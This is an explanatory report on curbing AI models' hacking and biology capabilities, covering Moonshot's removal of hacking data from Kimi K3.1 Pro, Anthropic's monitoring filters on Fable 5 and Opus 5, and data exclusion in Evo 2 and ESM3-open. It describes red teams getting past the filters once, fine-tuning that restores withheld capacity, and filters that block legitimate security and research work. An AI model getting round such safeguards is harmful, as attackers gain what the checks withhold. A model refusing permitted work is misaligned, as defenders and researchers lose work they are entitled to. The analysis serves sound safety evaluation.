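Mowshowitz expects that keeping a model smaller and avoiding hacking practice "won't work for long". He still thinks the delay helps, because defenders get wider access to a strong model in the meantime.

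### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with roughly 3 trillion weights. It also reported test results for a version trained with the hacking data left in, a comparison that was missing for Opus 5.

Moonshot removed hacking material from its training text and from its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It kept the general coding tasks. The company did this to limit misuse of the open release. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

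Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how Moonshot measured the effect. Its in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. It passes if it succeeds within three attempts. These are the scores that Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports:

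| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking data kept | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19.0%. The released model still solved 81% of them. Without the removal, the score would have risen 57.2 points from K3 to K3.1 Pro. The removal prevented only 9.5 points of that rise, about a sixth.

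According to Maier, Moonshot noticed the ability rising as it scaled up training after K3, and traced the rise to security material in its general data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Maier adds that the ability came with broad coding data, though no one had deliberately trained the model to hack. The scores suggest that training on general coding caused most of the rise. If the security material and tasks had been the main cause, removing them should have eliminated far more than a sixth of the rise, unless the filter missed a great deal.

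The timing of the removal may also have limited its effect. Maier writes that K3.1 Pro is built on the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, whatever K3 learned about hacking in pretraining was still in the weights when the filtered training began. Rathi and Radford found filtering far less effective when it started partway through training.

By its own figures, Moonshot met its aim. K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's open model with the hacking data, but scored lower without it. Moonshot also reports that the model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. However, a model can be behind the frontier and still be dangerous enough to worry about.

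The comparison covers only the exploit test, so it doesn't show whether the released model lost performance on other tasks. The released model is strong at coding, scoring 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, close to the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But the version with the hacking data might have scored higher, lower or the same.

Moonshot's exploit tasks are probably easier than ExploitBench's. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that K3.1 Pro's predecessor, K3, could not take full control of V8 in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The strongest models did so in 20 on average. K3 had solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, which also required it to run its own code. K3.1 Pro's score of 81% on Moonshot's tasks does not mean that it could break into Chrome 81% of the time.

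K3 was already good at attacking weaker targets. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts.

Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Nobody appears to have published a fine-tuning test or a government evaluation of the new model. Moonshot could run the most informative fine-tuning test, since it has both the data it removed and the 90.5% version as a target. If training on a small part of that data restored the 90.5% score, the removal would have been a minor obstacle. Even if restoring it were difficult, the removal would protect only the last 9.5 points, because an attacker would start with a model that scores 81% without further training.

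Moonshot argues that open models also help defenders, who can use them to inspect their own software, including old systems that nobody has examined closely. If finding flaws depends mostly on general coding skill, as the results for Opus 5 suggest, removing hacking data should leave defenders and attackers alike with much of the model's ability to find them.

### Filters in place of removal

A company that keeps a model's weights private can leave the capacity in and block requests to use it. Anthropic does this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model. It offers Fable 5 to the public with filters on hacking requests and restricts access to Mythos 5.

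Opus 5 has similar filters. A small detector, called a probe, monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation. When the probe flags something, a separate language model examines the conversation, and whether the conversation is blocked depends on both results. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers blocked conversations by default.

The cost of blocking to ordinary users depends on how often the filters stop legitimate work. Anthropic's results on FrontierBench, whose 74 tasks include engineering and computational biology, give an idea of that cost:

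| | Fable 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model that the filters flagged | 42% | 5% |
| Attempts with at least one flagged call | 26% | 4% |
| Score, with Opus 4.8 replacing the model on flagged calls | 33.7% | 44.4% |

A rough calculation shows what the filters may have done to Fable 5's score. Opus 4.8 scored 18.7% when it did the whole test itself. Suppose Fable 5's flagged attempts did no better than that, and call its score on the other attempts x:

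0.26 × 18.7 + 0.74 × x = 33.7

This gives x ≈ 39, so blocking would have lowered Fable 5's score by about 5 points. The same calculation for Opus 5 gives a drop of about 1 point. The actual drop for Fable 5 could be smaller, because it did part of the work in the flagged attempts, or larger if it would have done unusually well on those tasks. Anthropic does not say how many of the flags came from hacking filters and how many from biology filters.

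A standard test of unnecessary refusals would not have detected this drawback. When Anthropic gave its models harmless requests on sensitive subjects, Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of them. Anthropic ran that test without the model's filters, which did most of the blocking in practice.

Defenders have particular reason to complain, because their work looks like an attack. For example, they test a company's network by trying to break into it. Mowshowitz mentions reports that Hugging Face tried to respond to the July break-in with the ordinary commercial version of Claude. He blames Hugging Face for not getting an exemption through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which lifts some blocks for approved security researchers and companies. However, advance approval is little help to a company that first learns it needs an exemption during an attack.

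Anthropic has responded to such complaints by offering these exemptions and narrowing the filters. Opus 5 lets anyone search source code for flaws, because programmers need this to write secure software. Its filters still block searching for flaws in compiled programs, the form in which most commercial software reaches users, because attackers are more likely to have only that form. They also block writing exploits and testing whether a network can be broken into. Anthropic expected these filters to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5.

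Distinguishing source code from compiled programs is a compromise, because some defenders must examine software without its source, and attackers can read the source of any open-source project. Mowshowitz observes that the rule favours companies that share only compiled programs, but he still considers the narrower filters a very good trade if they stop nearly as many attacks.

Anthropic's tests suggest that the filters on Opus 5 work. They flagged almost the same share of harmful requests as the filters on Fable 5. Anthropic also had another model attack the filters, and it rarely succeeded, even with up to 400 calls per task and feedback on what had been blocked. One outside team spent about 100 hours looking for a way through and completed one harmful task, using a prompt that Anthropic does not expect to work well on other tasks. A second team failed after 16 hours, and a third company's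 automated attacker failed with 150 tries per task.

These results apply only while Anthropic controls access to the model, because anyone who obtained the weights could run it without the filters. Moonshot publishes its weights, so filters of this kind were never an option for its open release.

### Evo 2 and ESM3-open

Developers of biology models usually publish the weights, so they have relied on excluding data from training. Evo 2's developers trained it on DNA sequences but left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open's developers trained it on proteins but left out a large set of viral proteins.

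The two releases have been tested in different ways, according to Maiwald and colleagues. ESM3-open's developers showed that the filter made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but did little harm to its predictions for other proteins. This supports the claim that the filter reduced the capacity with little loss of performance.

Black and colleagues, a separate team, tried to restore the capacity in Evo 2. They fine-tuned the model on viral genomes its developers had excluded, and it improved at some tasks that could help someone do harm. Because the developers had published the weights, others could restore at least part of what the filter had withheld.

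Nobody knows how much of the withheld capacity fine-tuning restored, because nobody has an Evo 2 trained with the excluded genomes. Suppose the filtered model scored 20 on a viral task and fine-tuning raised the score to 35. If an unfiltered Evo 2 would have scored 36, fine-tuning restored nearly everything. If it would have scored 60, fine-tuning restored less than half. If it would have scored 25, the filter had withheld little, and the fine-tuned model is now more dangerous than an unfiltered one would have been.

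Maiwald and colleagues compared filtered and unfiltered versions of their own protein models and found that the filtered ones could be restored with few resources. This makes it likely that the same is true of ESM3-open, since it also learns from protein sequences. The result is weaker evidence about Evo 2, which learns from whole genomes and may need a different amount of data to recover the capacity.
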